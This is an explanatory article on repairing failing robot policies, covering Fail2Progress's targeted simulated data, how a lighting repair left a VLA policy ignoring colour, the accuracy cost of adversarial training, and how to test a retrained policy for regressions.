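In Fail2Progress, a robot chooses among skills such as pushing and placing, and plans with a model that predicts the result of each skill as relations such as "the can is on the shelf" or "the can is left of the box". The robot detects a failure when the relations after a skill differ from the prediction. It then rebuilds the scene in simulation and repeats the skill there. If the simulated result matches the real one, the prediction was wrong and more simulated data can correct the model. If the results differ, the simulator is inaccurate and Fail2Progress doesn't attempt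 a repair.

When the model makes a wrong prediction, the program looks for scenes in which the objects stand in the same relations as in the failed scene, and for actions whose results the model is least sure about. It searches for all these scenes at once, using a method that moves them towards suitable arrangements while keeping them different from one another. It then builds the scenes from simple shapes and runs the skill in each. The simulator supplies the correct outcome, so no demonstrations are needed.

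Huang and colleagues trained the original model on 40,000 simulated skill executions and added 20 new ones to repair it. The table shows how often the robot completed a simulated table-tidying task in 300 trials per method.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 11% |
| 20 more examples of the original kind | 13% |
| 2,000 more examples of the original kind | 16% |
| Original model, with replanning after a failure | 24% |
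| Targeted examples, adjusted one at a time | 45% |
| Targeted examples, found by repeated sampling | 53% |
| Fail2Progress | 86% |

All three targeted methods pursue the same objective, and even the weakest outperformed training on 2,000 ordinary examples. This comparison, which the RoboART experiment lacked, is strong evidence that the choice of data can matter more than the amount. Targeting might help less for a reliable policy, since the original model here failed in 89% of trials.

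The repair also carried over to some unfamiliar scenes. On a task of moving several objects at once, success was 87% with three objects, 81% with five and 71% with seven, although the model had never trained with five or seven. On the real robot, the method succeeded about 80% of the time, with ten trials for each number of objects. Adding noise to the robot's depth measurements lowered the method's performance. These tests cover only the repaired tasks, so they don't show whether the model still predicts the results of its other skills as well as before.

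### When a repair moves the failure

In some earlier results, fixing one failure led to others. After Shi et al. retrained a walking robot to resist pushes to the left, a new adversary toppled it to the right. In tests by He et al., specialist policies got worse on LIBERO and RoboTwin unless a gate limited when they took control. In tests by Srikanth et al., training on generated instructions lowered GR00T N1.6's success on the original ones, though fine-tuning on altered plug shapes caused a much smaller drop for the policies of Goel et al.

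The most detailed example comes from *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* by Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026). They used a form of Bayesian optimisation to vary a spotlight's colour, brightness, height and beam width and find the settings that most disturbed SmolVLA, a small VLA. The worst spotlight cut success to zero on all three groups of simulated tasks. They then trained another copy of the policy on images with randomly altered colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness, a common fix for this kind of failure. The table gives success rates over 500 rollouts each.

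| Tasks | Original, normal light | Original, worst spotlight | Repaired, normal light | Repaired, worst spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 0% | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 0% | 89.8% | 93.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 0% | 50.2% | 47.2% |

On the first two groups, retraining seems to have caused almost no loss in performance. The drop from 58.4% to 50.2% on LIBERO-10 is probably real, but a team that looked mainly at the spotlight results could easily have accepted it.

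The repaired policy had learned to ignore colour, because the random changes had included every possible hue. In a physical test, the robot had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. The original policy succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials under normal light, and the repaired one in at most 48.8%. A robot that always picked up a ball but ignored its colour would score about 50%. The repaired policy also kept a success rate of up to 90.5% on greyscale images.

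Watanabe and colleagues then repeated the training, altering the other properties but not hue. This version succeeded in 95.0% of trials on the ball task under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight, beating the original policy in both. Retraining on failures can improve ordinary performance if it doesn't teach the policy to ignore information the task requires.

The same effect may explain part of RoboART's improvement under light and table colours that its new data didn't include. Training under blue light and on a blue table may have taught the policy to rely less on colour in general. This would do little harm in RoboART, where an operator marks the object to grasp, but it could harm a policy that has to follow instructions such as "pick up the red mug".

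### The price of worst-case training

Engineers can also train a policy to withstand every change within a small limit, whether or not a search has found a failure there. This is adversarial training in its strict sense. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) measured its drawbacks on a wheeled robot that follows a person.

One network drove the robot using laser distance readings. Versions of it were trained under increasingly strict rules against driving forward when an object is closer than 20 cm. The stricter rules cover more combinations of readings, so that one close reading can be enough to trigger the rule, rather than three adjacent ones. Each version was then tested in seven standard scenarios, including a narrow hallway and a route around boxes.

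| Rule in training | Accuracy on validation data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Mild | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Stricter | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Strictest | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network completed everything, but artificial laser readings could make it drive at a large object 10 cm away. The other networks were provably immune to such readings but failed at everyday driving. Under the mild and stricter rules, they failed while the robot was moving forward, in situations close to those the rules covered.

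A second network recognised the person's hand gestures. Training it to withstand changes of one brightness step per pixel, out of 255, left the number of misread gestures at 2. Training it to withstand changes of two steps per pixel, which people still can't see, raised the number to 18.

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested five newer techniques on 456 models for driving, gestures and following a person. They concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy was still about ten times larger than the gains. In simulated driving, most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without a crash, while none adversarially trained against the largest changes could drive safely. Adversarial training harmed driving even more in autumn, which was missing from the training data.

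The gesture results are more encouraging than that conclusion suggests. The best network with ordinary training recognised 94.1% of new gestures correctly, but under 1% when an attacker altered the images. A much larger network, trained adversarially with a technique that also disturbs its internal weights, scored 88.9% on new gestures and 89.7% under attack. Losing about five points of accuracy on unaltered images could be reasonable for that much protection, though the network used 304 million parameters to classify three gestures.

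Retraining on the failures a search has found only has to improve a policy in particular scenarios, which is much easier than protecting it against every possible change. Lechner and colleagues' results therefore don't predict the effect of a repair like RoboART's, which improved ordinary performance. They do suggest that the loss of ordinary performance grows with the range of changes a policy must withstand, so engineers should limit disturbances in training to those that can plausibly occur.

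### Checking a repaired policy

A sound check runs the old and new policies through the same three tests:

- failures of the same kind that the trainer kept out of training
- a fresh search against the new policy
- the original test set

Testers have to rerun the old policy, as well as the new one, on the held-out failure scenarios because some of the failures were bad luck. Suppose a policy fails at random in 10% of rollouts, whatever the scenario, and testers record 100 failures. If they rerun those 100 scenarios with the unchanged policy, about 90 will succeed. A retrained policy that was no better would also succeed in about 90, and a team that tested only that policy would conclude that retraining had fixed 90% of the failures.

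If a search found 40 drops of wet mugs, most are probably near copies of each other, and a policy that memorised 30 would also handle the other 10. The team should therefore hold out a whole variant, such as wet glasses, as well as individual failures. Majumdar and colleagues similarly collected data in blue light and tested in red and green, and Huang and colleagues tested with more objects.

The search for failures in the retrained policy should start without the old failures, use the same budget as the search on the original policy, and sort the results by kind. A drop from 130 failures to 60 is an improvement only if the 60 aren't a new and more harmful kind. A second search method is also worthwhile, since a single learned adversary can miss a weakness. If the team uses importance sampling to estimate the failure rate, it needs a new proposal distribution, because the old one concentrates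 on scenarios that retraining may have fixed.

The old and retrained policies should face identical scenarios on the original test set, so that the team can list every scenario that used to succeed and now fails. This test has limited power for rare failures. By the formula for comparing two success rates, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 failures per 10,000 rollouts takes about 235,000 independent rollouts per policy. The original test set therefore mainly detects large, common regressions, and the search is needed to find new rare failures.

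LIBERO mostly missed the loss of colour vision in Watanabe and colleagues' case, so retraining calls for one more test. Before retraining, the team can list the cues that the repair might teach the policy to ignore, then write tasks that need them. For example, after training with varied wording, the robot should still respond differently to "put the mug on the shelf" and "take the mug off the shelf". A quicker test is to run the policy with the cue removed, as Watanabe and colleagues did with greyscale images. If success barely changes on a task that should need the cue, the policy isn't using it.

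Held-out failures also become less useful as tests with repeated use. If a team adjusts its training each time the policy still fails on a held-out scenario, it is in effect training on those scenarios, and a good score on them no longer shows how the policy handles new ones. Failures from the fresh search can replace them if the team sets some aside before the next round of training.
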